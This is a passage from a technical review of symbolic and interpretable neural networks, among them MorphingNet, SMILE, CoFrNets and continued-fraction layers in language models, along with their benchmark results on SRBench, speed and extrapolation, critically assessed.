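To test structure recovery, Gao and colleagues created 48 data sets from known formulas with 5, 20 or 50 inputs, most of which were irrelevant. They applied the procedure to 138 trained formulas. In the table, u, v and w are weighted sums of a few inputs, erf is the S-shaped error function from statistics, and J₀ is a Bessel function.

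| Generating formula | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) | 36 of 36 |
| e^(−a(u + 1)) sin(bv + c) | 29 of 34 |
| sin u + vw | 31 of 34 |
| erf(u) + cJ₀(v) | 0 of 34 |

The first three formulas use only functions on the list, and the program recovered them in 96 of 104 cases. One trained formula had 48 operations and 519 constants, after training on a million rows with 50 inputs. Structure recovery reduced it to

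y = 0.796 e^(z₂) sin z₁

z₁ = 0.621 − 0.234x₂ − 0.173x₃ + 1.72x₄

z₂ = 0.0647x₁ − 0.121x₂ + 0.0423x₃

This formula has eight constants and uses only four of the 50 inputs. Across all 138 cases, the median formula went from 23 operations and 107 constants to 7 operations and 10 constants.

Five of the eight misses had a tanh where the law has an exponential. The two can be nearly identical over a limited range, because 1 + tanh x is very close to 2e²ˣ when x is well below zero. These five formulas had test errors of at most 0.00002, but as x increases, the exponential keeps growing while the tanh levels off. The error bound applies only where there are data, so it cannot rule out such a substitution. The rewriting is also greedy, taking improvements as it finds them without reconsidering. Gao and colleagues report that changing the last digits of the inputs can change the final formula.

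The error function and the Bessel function were not on the list, and the program never recovered the formula that contains them. Its approximations had errors below one millionth and used a median of 13 operations and 23 constants. Gao and colleagues conclude that the list determines how a result is named, not whether the program finds a structure. That is fair for accuracy, but a physicist who reads the name J₀ can look up its zeros and the equation it solves, which isn't possible with a long approximation.

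The 96 successes came under favourable conditions, with noise-free data and formulas that resemble the network's own parts. For instance, the denominator 1 + cv² has the form 1 + Q² when c is positive. For the 130 known equations in SRBench, Gao and colleagues report how accurately the network fitted the data, but not how often structure recovery returned the equation.

### Which parts of the network matter

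Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see what each contributes, using 40 noise-free problems from eight families. The full network reached the target error on 24 problems with either kind of unit. When each unit and product port in the first layer could receive only one input instead of a weighted sum, the network reached the target on 16 problems with rational units and 18 with complex units. The median error was 5.2 times as high with rational units and 2.2 times as high with complex ones. The formulas also became longer, growing from 36 operations to 67 with rational units, because later layers had to rebuild the missing sums. The difference was small on noisy data.

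Product ports mattered much less overall. Without them, the network still reached the target on 22 or 23 problems, and its formulas were shorter. Units can build a product from differences of squares, as KANs do. But for sin u + vw, rational units succeeded on only one of five problems without product ports, compared with four with them, and the median error was 62 times higher. Gao and colleagues kept the ports because products are common in science, even though the ports make trained formulas longer on other problems.

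Pruning at a single middle level instead of trying all 31 reduced the successes from 24 to 16 for rational units and 13 for complex ones, and made the formulas longer. Trying all the levels takes about three times as much computing.

### A readable formula still needs a list

MorphingNet is a closed-form formula at every step of training, but with a median of 107 constants before rewriting, most of these formulas would be too complex to read. A second procedure rewrites the trained formula into a readable one, and this procedure again needs a list of functions. The list is less of a problem here than it would be during training, because a researcher who suspects a Bessel function can add it and rewrite the same trained formula without training the network again.

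### Starting from symbols instead

*SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) also goes from a continuous fit to a short formula, but keeps the list of base functions fixed during training. Each hidden layer has five units: a sine, a multiplication, an identity, a logarithm and an exponential. The multiplication unit raises each of its inputs to a trainable power and multiplies the results, so it can compute x², √x or x₁/x₂ by itself. The earlier LIES network needed a logarithm and an exponential in separate layers for this.

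Before training, SMILE tests whether the logarithm of the output y is roughly linear in the logarithm of each input, as in a power law. If all the inputs fit this pattern, it trains a network on y, or on 1/y if that looks simpler, which moves the denominator into the numerator. If one input breaks the pattern, SMILE selects data in which that input hardly varies and finds a formula for the others. A second network then learns the term or factor that the remaining input contributes.

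After training, the program repeatedly removes the connection or unit that contributes least to the fit and refits the remaining constants. It then rounds a constant such as 0.4998 to 1/2 if the estimated change in the output is below 0.001 for every data point. In the formula 0.4998x², rounding changes the output by 0.0002 at x = 1, which is within this limit, but by 0.02 at x = 10, which is not. MorphingNet has no rounding step, so it would leave the constant as a decimal. Rounding helps when the law contains numbers like 1/2 or π, but helps little with a measured constant such as 0.796.

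Montazerin and colleagues found that pruning and refitting mattered most, since leaving out either one reduced the share of Feynman equations recovered by about 35%. Leaving out the initial analysis or the rounding reduced it by about 15%. Without noise, SMILE came third in exact recovery, behind PySR and ParFam. At the highest noise level it came first, because its recovery rate had fallen by at most 8% and theirs by more than 30%. Montazerin and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to pruning and rounding, which discard small terms that mostly fit noise. Even so, SMILE recovered the bell curve only from noise-free data, though it recovered Coulomb's law for the force between two charges at every noise level.

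SMILE fits the data less accurately than the best programs because it uses only one or two hidden layers. Deeper networks improved the fit but did not recover more equations, since they left more connections to prune. MorphingNet can use a larger network because it prunes and refits at many levels and then rewrites what is left, but Gao and colleagues have not shown that it still recovers equations exactly when the data are noisy.

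## Additive and continued-fraction networks that are read in parts

Pruning and structure recovery aim for a formula so short that a person can read all of it. Other designs leave the network larger and arrange it so that people can read one component at a time. The simplest arrangement is an additive model, a sum of functions that each depend on one variable:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

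If a bank uses an additive network to predict missed payments from 24 inputs, its model is a sum of 24 curves, one for each input. One curve shows how much the size of last month's bill adds to the predicted risk, whatever the other 23 inputs are. The formula behind each curve can be long, because people look at the plot instead of the coefficients. However, the sum cannot represent xy, or any other function in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

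### Ladders of divisions

Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025), in *CoFrNets*, build networks from continued fractions, a design they first published in 2021. A continued fraction is a series of nested divisions:

a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …))

In a CoFrNet, each a is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Puri and colleagues call a continued fraction built from these terms a ladder, because the inputs enter again at every step. A ladder of depth n has terms a₀ to aₙ, and its only nonlinear operation is the reciprocal, 1/z.

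Every ladder is a rational function. At depth two, the innermost sum is a₁ + 1/a₂, or (a₁a₂ + 1)/a₂. Its reciprocal is a₂/(a₁a₂ + 1), and adding a₀ gives

(a₀a₁a₂ + a₀ + a₂) / (a₁a₂ + 1)

A ladder of depth two is a fraction whose numerator has degree three in the inputs and whose denominator has degree two. Each further step raises both degrees by one but adds only one weight per input and a constant. With ten inputs, a ladder of depth four has 55 coefficients, while a general fraction of the same degrees has 4,004. A single ladder can represent only a small share of those fractions, so a network takes a weighted sum of several ladders. Puri and colleagues prove that such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the numerator at each step may be a weighted sum instead of 1.

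CoFrNets come in three versions. In CoFrNet-F, every ladder receives all the inputs. In CoFrNet-D, each ladder receives only one input, so the network is an additive model that people can read as a set of curves. CoFrNet-DL combines single-input ladders with full ladders of depth two or more, which model the interactions between inputs.

### Reading the slope at one point

A full ladder has no single curve to plot, but there is a compact formula for its slope. The numerator and denominator of a continued fraction are polynomials called continuants. They start at the bottom of the ladder with K₀ = 1 and K₁ = aₙ. Each later one is the latest continuant times the next a up the ladder, plus the continuant before it:

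Kₖ = aₙ₋ₖ₊₁Kₖ₋₁ + Kₖ₋₂

At depth two this gives K₂ = a₁a₂ + 1 and K₃ = a₀(a₁a₂ + 1) + a₂, the denominator and numerator found above. A ladder of depth n equals Kₙ₊₁/Kₙ.

If wⱼₖ is the weight of the input xⱼ in aₖ, the slope of the ladder with respect to xⱼ is the sum, for k from 0 to n, of

(−1)ᵏ (Kₙ₋ₖ/Kₙ)² wⱼₖ

The signs alternate because each reciprocal reverses the direction of a change. Raising a₁ makes a denominator larger and the result smaller. Raising a₂ makes the result larger, because the change passes through two reciprocals.

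The function x/(x² + 1) is a convenient check. Setting a₀ to 0 and both a₁ and a₂ to x gives 1/(x + 1/x), which equals x/(x² + 1). At x = 2, K₀ is 1, K₁ is 2 and K₂ is 5. The weight of x is 0 in a₀ and 1 in the other two sums, so the slope is

0 − (2/5)² + (1/5)² = −0.16 + 0.04 = −0.12

Ordinary calculus gives (1 − x²)/(x² + 1)², which at x = 2 is −3/25, also −0.12.

Once a program has the continuants, it can quickly calculate the slope for every input. Each slope shows how a small change in that input would change the prediction, but only near one data point. The same function has a slope of +0.48 at x = 0.5.

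### Reading the whole ladder as a power series

Puri and colleagues describe a network for all inputs at once by expanding its ladders as power series in the inputs around zero and adding up the coefficients. The coefficient of x₁ measures the effect of x₁ alone, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ measures an interaction between x₁ and x₂. They use an algebra program for the expansion because deep ladders are too laborious to expand by hand.

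For x/(x² + 1), the series is

x − x³ + x⁵ − x⁷ + …

This series converges only when x is between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the function is 0.4, but the first four partial sums are 2, −6, 26 and −102. A power series around zero cannot converge beyond the nearest pole, real or complex, and this function has poles at the imaginary numbers i and −i, where x² + 1 is zero. It has no pole on the real line, so a plot of the function does not reveal the problem. Keeping the denominator positive for every real input therefore does not guarantee convergence. The coefficients can be trusted only if the data lie close enough to zero, and someone has to check this for each network.

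### Where clipping changes the function

To avoid dividing by zero, Puri and colleagues replace the reciprocal 1/z with

sign(z) / max(|z|, ε)

In the CoFrNet experiments, ε was 0.1, so the result is 1/z when z is at least 0.1 in size, and 10 or −10 otherwise. ParFam sets a similar floor on the size of the denominator, but it is ten thousand times lower. A CoFrNet also applies its floor at every division in the ladder.

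In the example, clipping changes the function exactly where the power series is centred. When x is between 0 and 0.1, the bottom division returns 10 instead of 1/x, so the ladder computes 1/(x + 10). Just to the right of zero, the trained network would have a value of about 0.1 and a slope of about −0.01, while the formula without clipping gives a value of 0 and a slope of 1. Just to the left of zero, the clipped value is about −0.1, so the network jumps by 0.2 where the series rises smoothly. The slope formula also fails there because it too ignores clipping. Both readings are exact only for data points at which no division in the ladder reaches the floor.

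### The 2021 experiments

Puri and colleagues first trained single full ladders on ten functions that researchers use to test optimisation programs, with 300 data points for each. The average error was between 7% and 36% of the function's range. An ordinary network with the same depth and about as many weights did worse on nine of the ten.

The ladder did best on the Matyas function, 0.26(x² + y²) − 0.48xy, and its power series came close to the original coefficients. But this function is an easy target, since fitting a general quadratic to noise-free data would recover the three coefficients exactly. A ladder of depth two cannot equal the function. The ladder's numerator and denominator have no common factor, so it is a polynomial only if a₁a₂ + 1 is constant, and then it is just a weighted sum of the inputs.

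The real data came from seven public datasets, and the table shows the percentage accuracy on six of them. The other interpretable models were additive models, a decision tree and a network that selects a few inputs.

| Dataset | CoFrNet-DL | CoFrNet-D | Best other interpretable model | Ordinary network | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 87 | 69 | 86 | 34 | 86 |
| Magic telescope | 86 | 76 | 85 | 65 | 86 |
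| Credit card | 71 | 66 | 72 | 50 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 87 | 38 | 40 | 35 | 99 |
| Review sentiment | 84 | 80 | 59 | 83 | 96 |
| Quora questions | 88 | 75 | 73 | 85 | 94 |

On the seventh dataset, ImageNet, CoFrNet-DL reached 69%, which Puri and colleagues compare to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

The ordinary network is a weak baseline. Its accuracies of 34% on Waveform, which has three classes, and 50% on the credit-card data, which have two, are about what guessing would give. The comparison with other interpretable models is more informative. CoFrNet-DL was about as accurate as they were on the three tabular datasets and far more accurate on images and text, where additive models do badly because a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

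CoFrNet-DL is also the harder version to read. Besides the single-input ladders, it could have up to 50 full ladders, with depths up to 50, although 12 or less worked best for most datasets. Puri and colleagues plot the curves of the most important single-input ladders, such as the one for the April 2005 bill in the credit-card data, but not those of the full ladders. On Waveform, the network with only single-input ladders was 18 points less accurate, so the plotted curves probably miss much of what makes the larger network accurate.

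For images, they used the slope formula to colour the pixels that mattered most, which were often an aeroplane's wings or a dog's face. For reviews, the important words included "good" and "bad". The highlights look sensible, but this is weak evidence that they reflect how the network reached its answer.

### Curves and surfaces

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rational ANOVA Networks*, limit interactions to pairs of variables, so that people can plot every component. The name comes from functional ANOVA, a way of splitting a function into parts that depend on one variable, two variables and so on. The network computes

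f(x) = Σ rᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum covers all the variables and the second covers only selected pairs. Each r is a trainable unit of the form P / (1 + softplus(Q)), where P and Q are polynomials and softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). Softplus is always positive, so the unit has no poles. A trainable gate starts each one-variable unit close to the line r(x) = x and lets it curve during training.

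A reader can plot each one-variable unit as a curve and each two-variable unit as a surface or heat map. A command in the software also shows how strongly each pair of variables interacts. A model with ten inputs and five pairs therefore has fifteen plots and one overview of the interactions.

The first of two problems with reading these plots is the choice of pairs. By default, the program picks them at random before training. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs, and if the law contains x₁x₂ but the program has not picked that pair, a single layer cannot represent it. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing pairs by simple rules raised accuracy by less than 0.3%, so random pairs may be good enough for prediction, but not for a scientist who wants to know which variables interact. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it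 a disadvantage of an earlier network of this type that the user must specify the components in advance.

The second problem is that the same function can have several sets of plots. For x₁ + x₁x₂, the network can put x₁ in the curve and x₁x₂ in the surface, or leave the curve flat and put x₁(1 + x₂) in the surface. The predictions are identical, but a reader of the first set would conclude that x₁ has an effect of its own, and a reader of the second that it does not. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* that this makes the components of such networks highly unstable, and they propose a network that allows only one split. A common way to make the split unique is to require every component to average zero over each of its variables. If x₁ and x₂ vary evenly between −1 and 1, this puts x₁ in the curve and x₁x₂ in the surface.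 The sum that Zhang and colleagues use has no such condition. CoFrNet-DL has the same ambiguity, because a full ladder can absorb part of a single-input curve.

### Rational ANOVA Networks at equal size

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested accuracy. They compared their network with ordinary networks, KANs and a third design with trainable activations, all with about the same number of parameters. On handwritten digits, handwritten letters and house numbers, it was within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with half a million parameters, it reached 58.8%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary network and 46.8% for the KAN. Puri and colleagues reported only 35% for their ordinary network on the same dataset, which is another sign that their baseline was weak. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, Zhang's network beat the ordinary network by seven to nine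 points. This result is so unlike those on similar datasets that it needs an independent check.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rational units and the additive structure separately and together, again on CIFAR-10, using networks with about a million parameters. An ordinary ReLU network reached 56.0%. Rational units alone raised this to 56.8%, the additive structure alone lowered it to 55.2%, and the two together raised it to 58.3%.

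The accuracy on images does not show that the networks are readable, and the deeper versions are harder to read because they feed the outputs of some units into others. In one test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the activations of a small vision transformer, replacing them with one-variable rational units. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.3% to 74.2% with the same 5.7 million parameters, but the network was still opaque.

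Zhang and colleagues base their claims about readable formulas on small physics problems. For 1/(1 + x² + y²), a network with 72 parameters had an average squared error of 0.00000013, about a hundredth of the error of an ordinary network with 5,300 parameters. They report that it recovered the coefficients in the denominator almost perfectly, and that other networks found the van der Waals gas law exactly.

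These units cannot represent either law exactly. The gas law has poles, which these units cannot have. The other law would require 1 + softplus(Q) to be a polynomial, which it is only when Q is constant. It can be very close to 1 + Q when Q is large, since softplus(5) is 5.007, but softplus(0) is 0.693. Reading the unit as P/(1 + Q) is therefore an approximation, and a poor one when Q is small or negative.

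### Ladders in language models

Researchers at IBM have since put continued fractions into language models. These models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A typical language model is a transformer, a stack of blocks in which attention moves information between tokens and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's list separately. In GPT2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters, each feed-forward layer expands a list of 1,600 numbers to 6,400 and shrinks it again, which uses about 20 million weights.

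In *CoFrGeNet*, which first appeared in January, Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026) replace the attention, the feed-forward layers or both, and train the resulting models from scratch. Their feed-forward layer passes one weighted version of the list through a smooth activation called Swish and multiplies the result by another weighted version, without expanding the list. A few ladders, between one and seven in the experiments, take this product as input, and a final weighted sum turns their outputs back into 1,600 numbers.

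Ladders in the feed-forward layers reduced GPT2-xl to 985 million parameters, and ladders in both places reduced it to 798 million. After the usual fine-tuning, these versions averaged 80.7% and 80.5% on eight language tasks, compared with 80.1% for the original. A Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters averaged 64.8% on another eight tests. It averaged 64.6% with ladders in the feed-forward layers, which reduced it to 2.1 billion parameters, and 62.5% with ladders in both places, which reduced it to 1.8 billion. Training these smaller versions took 6.6 and 6.4 days instead of 8.5.

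Dhurandhar and colleagues use continuants to make training and prediction faster, with the same recursion and slope formula that Puri and colleagues used to explain predictions. Division is slow on current hardware, and a ladder written as a ratio of two continuants needs only one division, however deep it is. With a division at every step instead, the version of GPT2-xl with both parts replaced took about nine times as long to make predictions.

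This change also reduces the problem with clipping, because the floor of 0.1 now applies only to the final denominator. For x/(x² + 1), that denominator is never below 1, so the network would match its formula everywhere. But when the model is in use, Dhurandhar and colleagues also restrict each ladder's output to its training range, so the formula no longer holds where it gives a value outside that range.

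### The November version

In *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (November 2026), Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues focus on the feed-forward layers. They compare the gated design with an older one that had two sets of ladders and no gate. They also test the gated design in Mamba-2, which processes text without attention, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward layers in each block and uses one for each token.

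To see whether the ladders matter, they trained models of about the same size with the gate but no ladders. The table gives the number of parameters and the average percentage score on eight tests. The tests for GPT2-xl differ from those for the other three.

| Model | Original | With gate and ladders | With gate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 1.5 billion, 80.1 | 985 million, 80.7 | 985 million, 74.8 |
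| Llama | 3.2 billion, 64.8 | 2.1 billion, 64.6 | 2.1 billion, 63.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.2 billion, 63.5 | 2.1 billion, 63.5 | 2.1 billion, 62.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 403 million, 43.8 | 204 million, 44.7 | 204 million, 41.8 |

The ladders raised scores in all four models by about one to six points. The GPT2-xl and Llama scores with ladders are identical to those in the current version of *CoFrGeNet*, so they do not independently confirm the earlier results. The tests on Mamba-2 and the mixture of experts are new.

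The November design also simplifies training. Deep ladders had been unstable, so *CoFrGeNet* trained the steps one after another, starting with a₀. Without that schedule, the perplexity on one set of Wikipedia articles was 26.7 instead of 17.1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The new version trains all the steps together and calculates each quotient from logarithms, as exp(ln|A| − ln|B|) with the right sign, where A is the numerator and B the clipped denominator. This also gave 17.1. Dhurandhar and colleagues say that logarithms smooth the gradients, but that cannot be the full explanation, because the two ways of writing A/B have the same derivative. The difference may come from rounding or from how the program handles clipped values.

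### What remains readable

Both papers measure accuracy, size and speed, but neither tests interpretability. IBM Research's *Replacing the ‘bones’ of transformer-based models* gives the motives as more efficient models and a wider choice of architectures. The November paper mentions "favorable interpretability properties", but supports this only by citing Puri and colleagues, who studied much smaller networks.

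With seven ladders per layer, GPT2-xl has 336 ladders in its 48 feed-forward layers. Each ladder is still a rational function of its inputs, and the slope formula still applies. But those inputs are 1,600 numbers that earlier blocks have mixed together, and none has a name like "April bill". The power series of a single ladder has about 1.28 million second-order terms. Getting slopes with respect to the original text would require combining the slopes of all the blocks, which ordinary training software already does for any network.

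The ladders are also a small part of an otherwise opaque model. By Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula for the size of their feed-forward layer, seven ladders of depth seven have about 90,000 weights, compared with 5.1 million in the ordinary matrices around them. Swish and the softmax function that turns scores into attention weights both contain exponentials, so the model as a whole is not a rational function.

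*CoFrGeNet*'s version of attention may be easier to interpret than ordinary attention, where a token's weight for an earlier token depends on a comparison of the two. In *CoFrGeNet*, the ladders take only the current token as input, and a trained matrix turns their outputs into one score for each earlier position. In their conference slides, *CoFrGeNets*, Dhurandhar, Vijil and colleagues report that a single ladder works at least as well as their previous design. With one ladder, the scores are a single number y times a fixed list of values, one for each position. A large positive y concentrates attention on the positions with the highest values, a y near zero spreads it evenly, and a negative y favours the positions with the lowest values. Plotting this list for each of the 48 blocks would show which positions it favours, but not what the model does with the words there.

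## Accuracy, extrapolation and cost against opaque networks and formula search

Most of the evidence on how symbolic networks compare with other programs comes from SRBench, a benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues released in 2021. It has 130 problems with known formulas. Of these, 116 are physics equations, mostly from Feynman's lectures, and 14 describe how small systems, such as a glider or predators and prey, change over time. SRBench also has 122 real datasets for which nobody knows the right formula or whether a short one exists.

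### Two scores

The first score for the known problems measures accuracy, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean)

A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. A program passes if its R² on test data is above 0.999, which allows a typical error of up to about 3% of the outputs' standard deviation. The second score is the share of problems for which the program recovers the known formula itself.

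A wrong formula can easily pass the accuracy test. Scholl and colleagues give an example from another benchmark. They trained ParFam on data from sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, with x between −1 and 1, and it returned

0.569x² − 0.742 sin(1.241x² − 2.059) − 1.655

Within that range, the two formulas differ by at most about 0.001. But at x = 3, the original gives −1.41 and the substitute gives 3.24, because the original stays between −2 and 0 while the substitute grows with x². Scholl and colleagues had to widen the data range for some problems in that benchmark because such substitutes were practically indistinguishable from the original formulas.

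The gap between accuracy and formula recovery can be very large. On the 96 SRBench equations without roots, logarithms or exponentials, EQL with division passed the accuracy test on 75% but recovered the correct formula for only 16.7%. ParFam passed on 93.8% and recovered 69.8%. The comparison was fair to EQL because Scholl and colleagues ran it with two groups of settings and kept the better result, and they left ParFam's unneeded base functions enabled.

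### ParFam's results

Across all the known problems, without noise, ParFam passed the accuracy test on 93.2% and recovered 55.6%. (A second table by Scholl and colleagues gives 91.7% for accuracy with the same settings.) ParFam had the highest accuracy of the programs they compared, with PySR second, and the two swapped places for recovery. Three others also recovered over 20 percentage points more than the rest: DL-ParFam; AI Feynman, which uses symmetries to split a problem into simpler ones; and uDSR, which combines several kinds of search with a neural network that proposes formulas.

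SRBench also tests programs on noisy data, with random errors of 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the outputs' typical size. PySR and ParFam handled the noise best, although only PySR has a noise filter. DL-ParFam recovered noticeably fewer formulas even with a little noise. ParFam was the most accurate program both with and without noise.

Real data has no formula to recover, so SRBench compares accuracy and formula length. Scholl and colleagues tested ParFam on the 77 datasets with at most ten variables and describe its performance as slightly weaker than on the physics equations but still among the best. The comparison also includes some opaque models, which do not produce formulas.

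The Feynman problems in SRBench use artificial ranges for the variables. A later version, SRSD-Feynman, uses realistic physical values, which run from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁸. Scholl and colleagues rescaled the data for every program and obtained these results on the easy and medium problems:

| Program | Recovered, easy | Recovered, medium | Accurate, medium | Average time, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 90% | 62.5% | 85% | 8,022 s |
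| ParFam | 76.7% | 47.5% | 80% | 8,478 s |
| uDSR | 66.7% | 40% | 82.5% | 7,740 s |
| DL-ParFam | 60% | 40% | 65% | 138 s |

DL-ParFam was about 60 times faster than ParFam on the medium problems, about 100 times faster on the easy ones and 55 times faster on SRBench. Trying DL-ParFam first and using the slower programs on whatever it fails to solve may be sensible for someone with many datasets or little idea of what to expect. PySR recovered more formulas than ParFam in about the same time, so these tests give no reason to prefer ParFam when recovery is the main goal.

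### MorphingNet's results

Gao and colleagues report the following percentages of SRBench problems with an R² above 0.999:

| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-GOMEA | 71 | 72 | 72 | 67 |
| AI Feynman | 74 | 73 | 69 | 12 |
| SBP-GP | 75 | 74 | 74 | 50 |
| Operon | 85 | 86 | 85 | 68 |
| MRGP | 88 | 87 | 83 | 3 |
| MorphingNet, complex units | 95.3 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
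| MorphingNet, rational units | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 70.1 |

The other programs' scores come from the original SRBench release, so the table leaves out PySR, uDSR and ParFam. This makes MorphingNet's lead look larger than it is. Without noise, MorphingNet is nine points ahead of MRGP but only about four ahead of ParFam's 93.2%. The comparison with ParFam is also rough, because MorphingNet could use up to 10,000 training points per problem and ParFam used 500.

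At the highest noise level, MorphingNet is two points ahead of Operon, a difference within the variation across MorphingNet's ten runs. Scholl and colleagues found that ParFam was also more accurate than Operon with noise, so ParFam may do as well as MorphingNet at that noise level.

MorphingNet's average at 10% noise also combines very different results for the two groups of problems. With rational units, it passed on 76.5% of the Feynman problems but only 17.1% of the 14 equations for changing systems. A rough calculation suggests that this is because long formulas are also less accurate when data are noisy and scarce. When a program fits p constants to n noisy points, the noise causes an error in the formula with a variance of about p/n times the noise variance. At this noise level, the noise variance is 1% of the outputs' mean square, while an R² of 0.999 allows an error of only 0.1%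 of their variance. A formula with 61 constants, the median here, therefore needs at least 610 training points, but each of the 14 problems has only 400 points in total. A formula with six constants would need about 60.

On SRBench without noise, the median MorphingNet formula had 59 operations and 216 constants before structure recovery. MorphingNet has no recovery score to compare with ParFam's 55.6%.

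### Eight problems, nine results

Gao and colleagues also ran several programs on the same data, one problem from each of eight families. The table gives the median error relative to the scale of the output, with and without noise, and the median length of the formulas found without noise. Brush is another genetic programming system.

| Program | Error, no noise | Error, noise | Operations | Constants |
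|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 0.0000079 | 0.0040 | 30 | 130 |
| MorphingNet, complex units | 0.000013 | 0.0048 | 34 | 130 |
| Brush | 0.000039 | 0.0065 | 20 | 17 |
| Operon | 0.000097 | 0.0055 | 13 | 16 |
| ParFam | 0.00094 | 0.0045 | 10 | 62 |
| PySR | 0.0024 | 0.0091 | 20 | 13 |
| KAN, with splines | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | – | – |
| EQL | 0.0095 | 0.024 | 31 | 46 |
| KAN, as a formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 | 34 |

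Without noise, MorphingNet with rational units is about 120 times more accurate than ParFam. With noise, its error is only about 11% lower than ParFam's, and ParFam does slightly better than MorphingNet with complex units. Nearly all the advantage therefore depends on clean data, such as simulation output.

Even the largest error in the table would roughly correspond to an R² above 0.999, so SRBench's accuracy test could not separate these programs. The very small errors matter mostly for structure recovery, which requires telling a sine from a close imitation of it. This is only possible if the trained formula is much closer to the law than the imitation is.

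Before structure recovery, MorphingNet's formulas have about eight times as many constants as Operon's. In the tests of structure recovery, the median recovered formula had 7 operations and 10 constants, while Operon's formulas for the same data had 16 of each. The recovered formula was also more accurate than Operon's in 137 of the 138 cases. Most of the test data came from formulas built from functions on the recovery list, which made short formulas easier to find.

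There were only eight problems, so different results on one or two could reorder the table. MorphingNet beat Brush on five of the eight, both with and without noise. It beat Operon on all eight without noise and on five with it. Gao and colleagues chose the problem families and ran the competing programs themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### What the 123-fold speed gain compares

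MorphingNet's training repeats the same matrix calculations, which suit a graphics processor (GPU). On datasets with a million rows, Operon took a median of 11.8 hours, while MorphingNet took 4.5 minutes with rational units and 6.3 minutes with complex ones. When the two were compared on the same dataset, Operon took a median of 123 times as long.

The hardware was very different, though. MorphingNet used three GPUs with four jobs on each, and Operon used four threads on an ordinary processor. Gao and colleagues also ran MorphingNet on an ordinary processor, with 16 single-threaded jobs:

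| Rows of data | MorphingNet's speed relative to Operon, processor | Same, with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 24.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 122.6 |

MorphingNet used four times as many threads as Operon in the CPU tests, so dividing its speed by four gives a crude comparison at equal computing power. By that measure, Operon is about four times faster at a thousand rows, the two are about equal between ten thousand and a hundred thousand, and MorphingNet is nearly three times faster at a million, though that last figure comes from only two datasets. Most of the 123-fold gain therefore comes from the GPUs. The gain is still useful to anyone who has GPUs, but some newer genetic programs also use them, and Gao and colleagues did not time any of those programs.

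Recovering the structure took a median of another 3.6 minutes on one processor core. PySR was 10 to 100 times slower than both programs.

### Outside the range of the data

An ordinary network usually predicts well between its training points, so a symbolic network needs some other advantage to justify the trouble of training it. Martius and Lampert looked for one outside the training range. They compared EQL with tanh networks, adding noise of 0.01 to the data and choosing the size and penalty of each network separately. Inside the training range, both kinds had errors close to the noise level. Their average errors outside it were:

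| Law and test range | Can EQL represent it? | EQL | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, up to 2 times the training range | Yes | 0.016 | 0.364 |
| Robot arm with four joints, twice the swing | Yes | 0.018 | 0.415 |
| ((1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄)/3, up to 2 times | Yes | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Pendulum on a cart, up to 1.5 times | No | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Pendulum on a cart, up to 2 times | No | 0.180 | 0.195 |

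For the simple pendulum and the robot arm, EQL was more than 20 times as accurate because it had found the law. In the third row, it could represent the law but missed it in nine of ten runs. It found a formula that approximated the law inside the training range but quickly departed from it outside. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine from EQL's base functions, EQL found the right formula every time and the error fell to 0.011. The unnecessary cosine had made the search fail, and the error inside the training range did not reveal this.

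The cart-pendulum's equations divide by sin²(x₂) + 1, and the original EQL cannot divide. Just outside the training range, EQL's error was more than three times the tanh network's, and further out both were poor. A network built from functions common in physics therefore extrapolates well if it has learned the governing equations, or something very close to them, but not in general.

Sahoo and colleagues repeated the cart-pendulum test after adding division. The median error outside the training range fell to 0.06, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary network and 0.19 for Eureqa, a genetic programming system. But one of the ten runs had an error of 4.2, more than four times the error from predicting zero everywhere. They also used 40 measurements from outside the training range to choose among the trained networks. In a test on eight randomly generated formulas, they could not identify the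 right network in most cases without such measurements, and even with them, they failed to find two of the formulas. Results would probably be worse for someone with no measurements from the new range.

They then used the learned equations to control a simulated cart with a pole hanging from it. The program had to swing the pole up and balance it after seeing two 20-second recordings of random movements, in which the pole mostly stayed near the bottom. At every step, the controller tried 1,000 random plans in the learned model and carried out the first action of the best one. It usually succeeded with EQL's equations, but with an ordinary network as the model, it swung the pole around and came nowhere near balancing it. This is probably the best practical argument in these studies for a symbolic network over an opaque one, because the task required predictions for positions that the training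 data hardly covered.

### Friction in a robot's joints

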